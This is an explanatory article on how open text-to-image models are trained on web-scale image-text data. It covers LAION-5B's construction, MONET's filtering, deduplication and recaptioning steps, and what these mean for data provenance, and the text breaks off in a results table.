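# Web-scale training data and fine-tuning on aesthetically selected images in open text-to-image models, and what they mean for data provenance

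## How text-to-image models learn from web images

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description. Developers train it on images paired with text, usually in two stages. Pre-training uses hundreds of millions or billions of these pairs, most of them from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, which developers often choose because the images look good. A model is considered open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

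Photographers, illustrators and shops made most of the images in web-scale training collections for their own purposes. How much anyone can later find out about an image's origin depends on how people assembled the collection and how much of the record of that origin survives training.

### Latent diffusion

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open training dataset from the company Jasper, describes diffusion models and the closely related flow models as the dominant designs for image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Early versions worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Much of that computing went into detail too fine for anyone to notice. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the work to a compressed version of the image, called the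 latent, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

Rombach and colleagues' method trains two systems in turn. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks an image to a smaller grid of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. At a compression factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. They tried factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Training was slow with little compression, and at 32 so much of the image was lost that the results stopped improving. Factors between 4 and 16 gave a good balance between training speed and image quality.

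The second system, the denoiser, trains on the latents. For each pair, the training program draws random noise and mixes it into the latent. A step number sets the amount: at a low step the picture is barely disturbed, and at the highest almost nothing of it remains. The denoiser receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, which a text encoder has turned into numbers, and it has to predict the noise that the program added. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the error shrinks. Averaged over the training data, the error is

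$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its caption. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns $x$ into the latent $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$. The step $t$ is a random whole number from 1 to $T$, $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and $z_t$ is the latent with the amount of noise set for step $t$. The text encoder is $\tau_\theta$, and the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates $\epsilon$. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over image-caption pairs, noise and steps.

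To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly with the user's text as the caption, and passes the cleaned latent once through the decoder. Rombach and colleagues applied the denoiser 250 times in their main text-to-image test. Their denoiser was a U-Net, an older kind of network, while many later models use a transformer, the design behind language models. Flow models are trained to predict a slightly different target. These later models still learn from pairs of images and captions.

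From each training example, the formula uses only the image and its text. It leaves out the web address, the photographer's name and the licence unless they appear in the caption. Every pair adjusts the same weights, so the finished file contains no list of the images used to train it. Training can still leave traces. Rombach and colleagues warned that generative models can reveal their training data, but added that nobody yet understood how far this applied to diffusion models. Anyone who wants to know where the images came from still has to start with the dataset.

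### CLIP and its embeddings

Nobody can check by hand whether billions of texts describe their images. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculated that a person working normal weeks would need 781 years to look at every image in the largest LAION collection for one second each. Dataset builders therefore use another model for this check, and for most of the field's history that model has been CLIP.

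In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). The researchers found the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction and 0 meaning no alignment.

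Training teaches the two encoders to match images with their texts. The program takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives $N \times N$ values. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the true pairs with more than a billion false ones. To do this well, the encoders have to represent what is in a picture in a way that fits how people write about pictures.

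These embeddings have several uses. Comparing an image's embedding with its caption's gives a score for how well the two match, and a cut-off on that score can be used as a filter. Comparing the embeddings of different images makes it possible to search for similar pictures. A small extra model that takes only the image embedding as input can learn to predict other properties, such as whether a picture has a watermark, whether it is pornographic, or how highly people would rate its looks (the aesthetic score). LAION built tools of all these kinds. According to its release post, computing embeddings for the whole collection with a larger version of CLIP took a week on 32 high-end processors. After that, each new score needed only a small calculation on the stored embeddings.

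Every score computed from CLIP embeddings shares their limitations. If CLIP gives two images nearly the same embedding, no scoring model built on top can tell them apart. Buschek and Thorp looked at the pairs with the highest matching scores in the LAION data and found mostly pictures containing words that the caption repeated. A photograph of a slide with its text as the caption can thus score higher than a well-described landscape. Outsiders cannot trace such tendencies to their cause because OpenAI published CLIP but not the 400 million pairs it was trained on.

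### How LAION built LAION-5B

LAION is a German non-profit organisation that set out to give researchers an open counterpart to large companies' private collections. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, appeared in March 2022 with 5.85 billion image-text pairs. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they made it.

LAION started with data from Common Crawl rather than crawling websites itself. Common Crawl is an American non-profit that has copied a large sample of the public web since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. The archive also includes files of metadata extracted from the pages. LAION's software searched these files for image tags with alt text, the description that a web page stores with an image for people who cannot see it.

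Alt text made web-scale training possible because it supplies free captions, but it often describes images poorly. Buschek and Thorp point out that website owners frequently write it for search engines and that some sites fill it in automatically. By their count, about 155 million of LAION-5B's image-text pairs come from Pinterest, 140 million from the shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site whose alt text seems to come straight from the slides. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have any alt text, so a dataset that requires it will lean towards sites with a commercial reason to provide it.

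From there the process was mechanical:

1. A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts too short or odd to classify.
2. About 300 cheap rented machines downloaded the images, in batches of 10,000 links.
3. The software dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with repeated links and suspiciously large files.
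4. CLIP computed an embedding for each remaining image and text, and the software discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26.

The CLIP step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion without a clear language. LAION chose the two cut-offs after people had looked at test results, according to *LAION-5B*, the post announcing the release (Beaumont, 2022). Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the pairs sit within 0.01 of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have removed about 937 million of them. Schuhmann and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, the only one available when they began, and expect that it kept some badly matched pairs and removed some good ones.

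LAION then published a list of the images, without the images themselves. Each entry gives an image's web address, alt text, width and height, CLIP similarity, and estimates of whether it is watermarked or unsafe. In *Questions, answered*, LAION calls its datasets indexes to the internet and explains that it discarded the images after scoring them. Anyone who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download the images from their original addresses, so the images they get depend on which links still work at the time. LAION supplies a tool that can download 100 million images in about 20 hours on one machine.

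Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only. The makers of Stable Diffusion, which brought open image generation to a wide public, trained it on parts of the dataset anyway. After outside researchers found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) still takes some of its 137 million training pairs from LAION's English subset.

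### Two stages of training, two kinds of openness

Pre-training starts with an untrained denoiser and teaches it what things look like and what people call them, which requires broad data. *Mage-Flow* (2026), for example, started with roughly 10 billion raw image-text pairs and kept about 1.3 billion. Fine-tuning starts with a trained model and can minimise the same loss on different data. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was trained on LAION's broad English subset and also on two selections from LAION's collection, one of high-resolution images and one of images with high aesthetic scores.

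The developer who trains a model on web images need not be the one who fine-tunes it. In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released a base model for others to fine-tune (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). From the first day it supported LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and so runs on modest hardware. The style of a picture from such a model may come from a few images that a hobbyist added, while the model's ability to draw hands and horses may come from data that the hobbyist has never seen.

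That release also shows that a model can have open weights without open data. Anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Black Forest Labs explains that images contribute spatial detail, video contributes motion and audio contributes information about events, but nobody could use that explanation to check whether a particular photograph was in the training data. Such limited disclosure is normal. *i1* (2026), a paper on a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on public datasets, notes that the leading open-weight image models do not disclose their training data, and that models with open weights, data and code still fell well short of them in quality.

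The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under that definition, a model with downloadable weights qualifies only if its developer supplies the code and a complete description of the training data, including where the data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. The developer may withhold data that cannot be shared, provided the description covers it.

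### Provenance as four questions

A training image's provenance is better treated as four questions than as one fact, because answering one reveals little about the others. The *source* is where the collector got the file. The *maker* is whoever took the photograph or drew the picture. The *terms of use* are the conditions on which the image was available. The *processing history* is everything that happened to the image and its caption between the web page and the training run.

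One record in *laion samples*, a dataset that a third party uploaded to the data-sharing site Hugging Face, shows that an image's source can be recorded without its creator or licence. The image is an audiobook cover, and its source is an address on one of Amazon's image servers. The caption includes the names of the book's author and narrator, but not of anyone who designed or photographed the cover. The licence field contains a question mark. The record includes a little of the processing history. The image measured 125 by 125 pixels before and after the download, and its similarity to the caption was 0.43, which is high, probably because the title is printed on the cover.

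Terms of use are the easiest of the four to misread. Aubin and colleagues' overview of MONET's sources lists LAION under "CC-BY-4.0", a permissive licence. Beaumont's post says that LAION applied this licence to its list of links and captions, while the images "are under their copyright". The listed licence therefore doesn't give permission to use the tens of millions of images that MONET takes from LAION.

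Processing can also separate an image from a provenance record that was once adequate. In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image*, a model wrote new captions for the web images, and the developers kept the original text only where it matched the image well. This helps training, but a new caption is unlikely to include a photographer's name that appeared in the old one. MONET contains nearly 14 million synthetic images. Tracing who made a synthetic image leads to another model, and then to that model's own training data.

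Dataset size complicates all four questions. The training loss is an average over image-text pairs, so each pair in a pre-training set of 1.3 billion has a 1.3-billionth share in it. During fine-tuning on a thousand pairs, which comes last, each has a thousandth. The images that most shape a model's look may therefore be a tiny part of its data, and a developer can describe the pre-training set in detail without mentioning these images.

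## How billions of web images are filtered down to a training set

Developers filter web collections like LAION-5B again before training on them. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues published how many images each filtering step removed.

The filtering began with about 2.9 billion image-text pairs from six existing collections. LAION's English subset supplied 2.1 billion, and COYO, a similar collection of web images with alt text, supplied another 747 million. The other four are much smaller: Common-Catalog (14.6 million Flickr photographs), Megalith (9.6 million, also from Flickr), Conceptual-12M (11 million web images) and a high-resolution set of 14,000 images. Some of this data had already been filtered, since LAION's CLIP filter had removed about nine in ten of its candidates.

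| Step | Rule for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and looks (LAION and COYO only) | Smaller than 512 by 512 pixels, or aesthetic score below 5.0 | about 2,756M | about 91M |
| Copies within each source, smaller and synthetic sources now included | Same web address or matching perceptual hash | 19.7M | 121.1M |
| Re-LAION check | LAION pair missing from the cleaned release | 1.29M | 119.8M |
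| Safety classifiers | Any one of three flags the image | 1.19M | 118.6M |
| Copies across sources | Same web address or matching perceptual hash | 1.94M | 116.7M |
| Near copies | Copy-detection similarity of 0.75 or more | 5.22M | 111.5M |
| Size, all sources | Smaller than 512 by 512 pixels | 1.86M | 109.6M |
| Blocked domains | Address contains a stock-photo provider's name | 2.42M | 107.2M |
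| Watermarks | Either of two detectors flags the image | 3.36M | 103.8M |

### Size and looks

The first filter kept only pairs whose image measured at least 512 by 512 pixels and had an aesthetic score of at least 5.0. This reduced 2.847 billion pairs to 91 million, or 3.2%. Later steps removed another 37 million, of which 19.7 million were copies within the separate sources and 17.3 million were pairs from the merged pool. The first filter therefore accounted for almost 99% of all pairs removed.

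The order of the steps inflates that ratio. If the team had looked for copies first, deduplication would have removed the duplicates among all 2.8 billion images, probably far more than the 27 million that MONET's later steps found. The first filter was still more selective by rate, since it kept 3% of its input while the later steps kept 74% of theirs.

Aubin and colleagues do not give separate counts for the two conditions, so it is unclear how many images failed on looks and how many on size. The audiobook cover mentioned earlier, at 125 by 125 pixels, would have failed on size alone. Both conditions apply even to a rare subject that exists only in a small or plain picture. Aubin and colleagues acknowledge in their launch post that overly strict filters lose rare and valuable images.

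The smaller collections and the synthetic images skipped the aesthetic filter, so only about 62% of the pairs in MONET had to pass it. Images from the smaller collections were far more likely to reach the final dataset, which kept 56% of Conceptual-12M, 75% of Common-Catalog and 83% of Megalith, but only about 2% of LAION's pairs.

A dataset of the same size can be built without an aesthetic score. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) started from 110.6 million images on Flickr and Wikimedia with licences that permit commercial use. It used a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to find pictures that were nearly blank, badly blurred or badly exposed. That removed about 0.3%. After safety filtering and deduplication, 101.3 million images remained, or 92% of the starting pool, compared with about 3% of the real images in MONET. GPIC's main selection was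 the choice of websites and licences, made before any filtering.

### Safety: one flag is enough

After merging the sources, Aubin and colleagues dropped the LAION pairs missing from Re-LAION, the cleaned 2024 release. They then ran three classifiers on the remaining images: Falcon, Private Detector from the dating app Bumble, and one of Jasper's own. Falcon returns yes or no, while the other two return a score that counts as a flag above a set threshold. They removed every image flagged by at least one classifier.

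Such a rule makes sense because classifiers miss different things. Suppose that classifier $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of the harmful images and wrongly flags a share $f_i$ of the harmless ones. For the combination, the share of misses $m$ and the share of wrong removals $f$ obey

$$m \le \min_i m_i, \qquad \max_i f_i \le f \le \sum_i f_i$$

In words, the combination misses no more than its best member does, but it wrongly removes at least as much as its worst.

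In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested Private Detector and two other public classifiers, and their results show the size of the trade-off between missing pornography and flagging harmless art. Private Detector missed about 28% of 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The best of the three, NudeNet, missed 4.2%, so removing every image flagged by at least one classifier would have missed at most that share. The researchers also tested 3,173 nudes from the art site WikiArt, all of which they counted as harmless. Private Detector flagged 7.4% of these. At least one classifier flagged 1,252 (39%), while all three flagged only 81.

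MONET's other two classifiers are different, so these percentages do not apply to them, but they probably err in the same direction. Aubin and colleagues found that images just above Private Detector's threshold were mostly mild or harmless, with the nudity typically in paintings and sculptures. They also found that Falcon rejected many images that were not clearly unsafe. These losses are also uneven. In Riccio and colleagues' test, Private Detector flagged 7.7% of the female nudes and 4.5% of the male ones.

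The amount of harmful material that remains is harder to estimate. The MONET team took a small set of unsafe images, inspected the 100 nearest neighbours in the dataset and found nothing more to remove, but this is weak evidence about a pool of 118.6 million images. The team used the same detectors on its synthetic images, where they may be less reliable, because *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on real-world images become less effective on AI-generated ones.

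Image classifiers also don't check the text paired with each image. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found that filtering a sample of LAION's English pairs with an image classifier left some hateful and targeted alt text in place. MONET includes the original captions where they exist, so it has the same gap. GPIC avoids the problem by leaving out the source text.

The share of images that a safety filter removes is a poor guide to how safe the remaining set is. MONET's safety steps removed 2.1% of the merged pool, and GPIC's removed 0.35%. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) removed around 19% of the pairs downloaded from Common Crawl addresses, but it also screened the captions, and its pool had been through far less filtering beforehand.

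### Two ways to find a copy

A model trained on the same picture many times is more likely to memorise it, so developers try to keep one copy of each. Copies with the same web address are easy to match. To find the others, Aubin and colleagues used two methods that miss different kinds of duplicates.

Perceptual hashing reduces an image to a fingerprint of 64 bits:

1. The program converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels.
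2. A mathematical operation called the discrete cosine transform rewrites those pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shifts between light and dark to fine detail.
3. The program keeps the 64 broadest patterns and discards the rest.
4. It writes a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ between their fingerprints. Recompressing or resizing a photograph barely changes its fingerprint, because these changes mostly affect fine detail. Mirroring or cropping it moves the broad areas of light and dark, and the distance can then be as large as between unrelated pictures. The method also produces false matches. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small on a plain background, had fingerprints only one bit apart.

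To catch mirrored and cropped copies, the team used Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), a neural network from Pizzi and colleagues' *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). SSCD represents an image as 512 numbers, which are compared by cosine similarity, as with CLIP. CLIP learns which pictures fit which words, so it gives similar embeddings to two different photographs of the same beach. SSCD instead learns to recognise a picture after someone has altered it, and *Vector search with small radiuses* (2024) describes a part of its training loss that pushes apart the embeddings of pictures that look alike but are not copies.

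Aubin and colleagues retrieved the 64 nearest neighbours of every image and treated a similarity of 0.75 or more as a copy. SSCD's developers recommend this threshold because 90% of the matches it gives on their test data are correct. They tested 50,000 query images, of which 10,000 are copies of something in a reference set of a million. The proportion of copies in a web collection may be quite different, which would change the 90% figure. The MONET team therefore also examined random pairs at different levels of similarity and judged that those above 0.75 were consistently near copies.

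Chandrasegaran and colleagues used SSCD on GPIC and set a much stricter threshold for duplicates. They found distinct photographs, with a different pose or viewpoint, among pairs with similarities above 0.90 and even between 0.95 and 0.9625. They removed an image because of a single match only above 0.9625. Below that, they thinned out groups of at least five images linked by similarities above 0.90. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a copy, and partly due to the GPIC team wanting to keep openly licensed images, which are scarce. But their pool came mostly from Flickr, where people upload bursts of nearly identical shots. MONET also contains 19 million Flickr photographs, so its threshold of 0.75 has probably removed some distinct ones.

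SSCD can also mistake different images with text for duplicates. It gave two bar charts a similarity of 0.92 because they used the same template, although their titles and data had nothing in common. Aubin and colleagues regret the removal of such images because a model could learn to draw legible text from them.

After matching, the program groups linked images. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in one group, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly. The program keeps one image per group, chosen for its resolution and aesthetic score. This may not be the one the photographer published. If a shop's copy is larger, the program keeps that copy and records its address as the source.

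### Stock agencies and watermarks

The final filters applied the 512-pixel rule to all sources, which mostly affected the smaller collections, and then removed images likely to belong to picture agencies. The domain filter removed an image if its web address contained the name of a known stock-photo provider. Dreamstime accounted for 1.45 million of the 2.42 million removals, compared with 225,000 for Shutterstock.

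This rule is exact and takes little compute, but it checks only an image's web address. It removes a picture hosted by an agency but keeps the same picture if it is hosted by a newspaper that bought it. A watermark detector can catch some of these copies, but not licensed copies without a watermark, and most of the images removed from Unsplash and Pexels had none either. A list of large agencies also doesn't protect photographers who publish on personal websites.

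Jasper's watermark detector scores each image from 0 to 1, and the team set the cut-off by hand at 0.34. This step removed 2.70 million images. LAION's public detector then flagged about 660,000 more. Some of these must be false alarms, but a single detector still seems to miss many watermarks. Jasper Research's project page describes an earlier version of MONET, which had 104.9 million pairs and was filtered with only the in-house detector, so the second detector explains part of the difference from the paper's 103.8 million.

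### Captions from four models

Recaptioning changes the words a model learns to associate with the images that pass filtering. It took about 79% of MONET's 175,000 GPU hours. Aubin and colleagues compared candidate captioning models on 100 images and chose four. Florence-2 produces a short caption close to what a user might type, while ShareGPT4V, InternVL3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produce whole paragraphs. The training program can pick a different caption each time an image comes up.

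The new captions are clearly better when the web caption was written to sell something. For one picture captioned "The Periodic Table – Helium Art Board Print", they add the potted plant, the pencils, the scissors and the colour of the lettering. In a study, people who compared captions for the same image also judged the long ones from Gemini and InternVL3 better than the original web captions.

Generated captions can also omit information found in the original web captions. The web caption of one photograph reads "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on." None of the four models' captions mentions nursing. Gemini's caption describes the brother holding the baby while both parents watch, and ShareGPT4V's gives everyone in the family glasses. In their launch post, Aubin and colleagues argue that using several models helps because they are unlikely to invent the same details. That is a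 reasonable argument about invented details, but using several models does not help when all four miss the same fact. According to another web caption, someone designed the pictured chess set in 1920 from objects in a studio; a placeholder had already replaced the designer's name. The generated captions describe cones, spheres and wood, but no model could have identified the date or the studio from the picture.

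Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned 100 million images for GPIC with a 4-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 1,520 images whose captions people had corrected, using a language model as the judge. The captioner scored 1.68 out of 2 for the overall summary and 1.55 for assigning properties such as colours to the right objects, so small errors are common in its captions.

Aubin and colleagues tested whether a mix of captioners makes a better image model. They had four models caption ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then trained one image generator on each set of captions and a fifth on a mix. The mix did best at matching pictures to varied prompts but worst on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. It scored 8.0, where lower is better, against 5.2 for ShareGPT4V's captions alone. They chose the mix, defensibly,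 because it was more robust to different ways of writing a prompt.

### Images made by other models

About 13% of MONET consists of pictures generated by three open models: Z-Image, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2-klein-4B. The prompts came from MONET's new captions and a public prompt collection, and a language model expanded them. About 97% of the generated pictures passed the filters.

To see how such images affect a model, Aubin and colleagues trained six generators on ImageNet with different shares of FLUX.2 pictures mixed in. They measured FID and diversity, meaning how much ten pictures for the same prompt differ.

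| Synthetic share | FID (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

The last row shows the clear result. A model trained only on another model's pictures did much worse and produced less varied images, but making a quarter of the training images real photographs prevented both problems. The differences among the other rows are small, with one training run for each. In their launch post, Aubin and colleagues put the optimum at around 50% synthetic images, although the paper's lowest FID is at 75%. Neither figure supports MONET's own 13% as a way to improve FID, since a model with 10% scored about the same as one with none. The better argument for synthetic images is that they improved the match between picture and prompt.

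### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Aubin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on MONET alone. It scored 0.74 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture shows the right objects in the right number, colour and position, and 85.56 on DPG, which uses longer prompts. It beat FLUX.1 Dev, a 2024 model three times its size, which scored 0.66 and 83.84. It scored lower than Z-Image (0.84 and 88.14), which had supplied some of its training pictures, and Qwen-Image (0.87 and 88.32). It was weak at positioning objects and producing legible text. The team attributes the poor text to a shortage of suitable images.

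The phrase "MONET alone" needs a qualification. Training began with 75% synthetic images, and the team later lowered the share to 50% and then 30%. If the training program sampled evenly within each group, it used each synthetic image about 20 times as often as each real one at the start, and nearly three times as often at 30%. The scores therefore depend more on the three models that generated the images, and on those models' training data, than one would expect from the synthetic images' 13% share of the dataset.

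A second experiment comes closer to testing the filters. The team trained the same kind of model on 103.8 million pairs drawn at random from the unfiltered pool, and the model trained on MONET did better on GenEval, on the match between image and text, and on aesthetic score. The higher aesthetic score is unsurprising because the filters had selected for it. The other two results are more informative, but they reflect the whole process, so they don't show whether the cut-off of 5.0 helped or whether the gains came mostly from better captions and synthetic images.

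Gadre and colleagues designed DataComp to compare filters. They fixed the training code, the amount of computing and a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, so that only the filter could vary. They scored each filter by how well the resulting model performed on 38 tests. With no filter, the model classified 72.3% of ImageNet's pictures correctly. LAION's rule, a fixed cut-off on CLIP similarity, raised this to 75.5%. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity, as computed by a larger CLIP model, gave 76.4%. The best filter combined that rule with a preference for images resembling those in ImageNet. It kept only 1.4 billion pairs and reached 79.2%, though a filter built around ImageNet has an obvious advantage on an ImageNet test. The average over all 38 tests also rose, from 62.1% with no filter to 66.3% with this one.

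A smaller random subset was never better than a larger one, so the benefit of filtering came from which pairs the filter kept. The ranking of filters stayed fairly stable between small and large experiments, which lets a developer test filters in small runs. The smallest runs took four hours on one processor.

However, DataComp cannot settle the case for an aesthetic cut-off, because its models are CLIP models, which recognise and retrieve pictures. A dull but clear photograph of a kettle may be ideal for learning to recognise kettles. Testing MONET's first filter in the same way would mean training one image generator several times, with the same captions and amount of computing, and changing only the minimum score.

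## How much data pre-training needs

MONET holds a little over 100 million image-text pairs, while *Mage-Flow* used 1.3 billion. Such totals mix three quantities that can vary separately: the number of distinct images, the number of images a model processes during training (counting repeats), and the variety of concepts in the pictures and captions. A simple formula links the first two:

$$E=\frac{S\,B}{N}$$

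Here $N$ is the number of distinct images, $S$ is the number of training steps, and $B$ is the batch size (the number of images processed in each step). $E$ is the average number of times the model trains on each image.

### Few images, many passes

*PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on only 25 million images. One million came from ImageNet, 10 million from SAM (a collection made for teaching models to outline objects), and 14 million from sets of images chosen for their looks. The model had an FID of 7.32 (lower is better) on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 9.62 after training on about 2 billion images.

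However, the steps and batch sizes that Chen and colleagues list for each stage imply that training processed about 3.3 billion images, counting repeats. The main stage ran for 150,000 steps of 11,392 images each, so it went through the 10 million SAM images about 171 times. The 25 million total also leaves out the data used to train three ready-made components: the autoencoder, the text encoder and LLaVA, the model that wrote the captions.

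More passes over the same images do not always help much. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that PixArt-α, retrained on the SAM images, scored 0.19 on GenEval after ten passes and 0.20 after twenty. A second run on the same images with a better-chosen learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) did better throughout. A performance gap between two published models may therefore have nothing to do with their data.

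To test how few distinct images a model needs, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *CommonCanvas*, trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random subsets of LAION. Scores were no better with 90 million images than with 10 million. Results changed noticeably only below 10 million, and training on 1 million failed. But all the scores came from COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes, so the test could not show whether models trained on the smaller subsets were worse at depicting rare subjects.

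The supplement to *CommonCanvas* (2024) gives a rough reason why the limit should lie near a million. If each weight can store one number, a model can memorise at most

$$N_c=\frac{N_p}{c\,H\,W}$$

images, where $N_p$ is the number of weights and each latent is a grid of $H$ by $W$ points with $c$ numbers at each. Stable Diffusion 2's denoiser has 866 million weights and, at this resolution, the latent has 4 × 32 × 32 numbers, which gives about 0.2 million images. With far more images than that, the model has to learn general patterns. With about a million or fewer, it may overfit, meaning that it fits its training images at the expense of everything else.

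Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, trained latent models on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The models began to overfit after about 200,000 steps, though pasting parts of images into one another delayed the overfitting. A model that worked directly on pixels did not overfit in the same training time. This difference is consistent with the formula, since a 256 by 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers and its latent only 4,096.

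Degeorge and colleagues matched much larger models on GenEval, but one of their diffusion models had an FID of 6.3 on ImageNet and 45.7 on COCO. It had learned to produce photographs like those in its training collection far better than photographs in general. The researchers also cite a 2026 scaling study by Chickering and colleagues, which found that image models need roughly ten times as much data per weight as language models to make the best use of computing, but can be trained repeatedly on the same data with little harm.

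### What more images add

In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained the same model with the same settings on four datasets: a billion raw web images, a filtered subset of 250 million of those, a second clean collection of about 360 million, and the two clean sets combined. Their main measure was TIFA, which checks a generated picture against its prompt by having another model answer questions about the picture.

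The model trained on the filtered subset scored about as well on TIFA as the one trained on all billion images. Training on the two clean sets together raised the score faster, and to a higher final value, than training on either alone. A larger model reached 0.82 in 100,000 steps on the combined set, 2.5 times as fast as on the 250 million images.

Some of that gain may come from generated captions rather than the extra images, since the combined set had such captions and the single sets apparently did not. In a separate test on the 250 million images, mixing in generated captions raised TIFA from 0.810 to 0.835 but made FID slightly worse.

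Li and colleagues fitted a curve to their results for clean data:

$$S_{\text{TIFA}}=0.64\,D^{0.03}$$

$D$ is the number of image-noun pairs in millions, so a picture whose caption has seven different nouns counts seven times. The exponent is so small that doubling the pairs raises the score by only about 2%, and raising it by 10% takes roughly 24 times as many. The quality of the pairs also matters. The raw billion had almost as many image-noun pairs as the combined set with generated captions but gave much worse results.

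### Denser captions, fewer words

Counting nouns also shows what recaptioning does to variety. Chen and colleagues compared samples that, from their totals, each contained about 11 million images.

| Images and captions | Nouns per image | Distinct nouns used more than ten times |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, web captions | 6.4 | 210,000 |
| LAION, LLaVA captions | 20.9 | 85,000 |
| SAM, LLaVA captions | 29.3 | 23,000 |

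LLaVA's captions had three times as many nouns per image as the web captions but less than half the vocabulary. Some of the missing words were probably unimportant, since web captions are full of product codes. Others must have been the names of places, people and things that LLaVA did not recognise.

Denser captions still help a great deal with ordinary subjects. When Degeorge and colleagues replaced captions of the form "an image of" plus a category with long descriptions, one model's GenEval score rose from 0.11 to 0.55 with the same training images. *Lens* (2026) describes a model trained on 800 million densely captioned images and attributes part of the model's training efficiency to the extra information in each batch. However, captioning models can only add the names of things they can recognize.

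### A chosen half against the full set

Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, chose images by their effect on training. (Yandex's fine-tuning dataset has the same name but is a different project.) Their method works in four steps:

1. A small network, the rater, gives each training image a weight.
2. Two copies of a small image generator learn from the weighted images. One copy also learns from a separate validation set.
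3. The rater raises the weight of images on which the copy with the validation data has the lower error.
4. Once trained, the rater scores the whole collection, and a sampling rule picks the subset.

The third step uses a meta-gradient: it changes the rater according to how its weights affect another model's training. To save computing, Ding and colleagues assume that the copy without the validation data has almost no error left. The update then becomes

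$$\Delta\mu=-\alpha\,\ell_i\,\nabla_\mu w_i$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the change to the rater's own weights $\mu$, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\ell_i$ is the generator's error on image $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the rater gives that image. The gradient $\nabla_\mu w_i$ is the direction of change in $\mu$ that raises $w_i$ fastest. The larger the error, the harder the update pushes the image's weight down. Easy images therefore rise to the top, and the highest-rated fifth consists mostly of clean, simple pictures, often on plain backgrounds.

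Training on the top-rated 6 million of 30 million LAION images gave an FID of 48.2, far worse than about 20.7 for a random 6 million. The sampling rule therefore discards the top of the ranking and draws mostly from the middle and lower-middle, which brought FID down to 18.2. The researchers chose this range after looking at the ranked images, so the selection depended on their judgment as well as the rater's scores.

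They then compared halves of the same 30 million images, using a 0.3-billion-weight model and three passes over each set.

| Training set | Hours | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30M | 65.3 | 17.48 | 0.2336 | 0.2752 |
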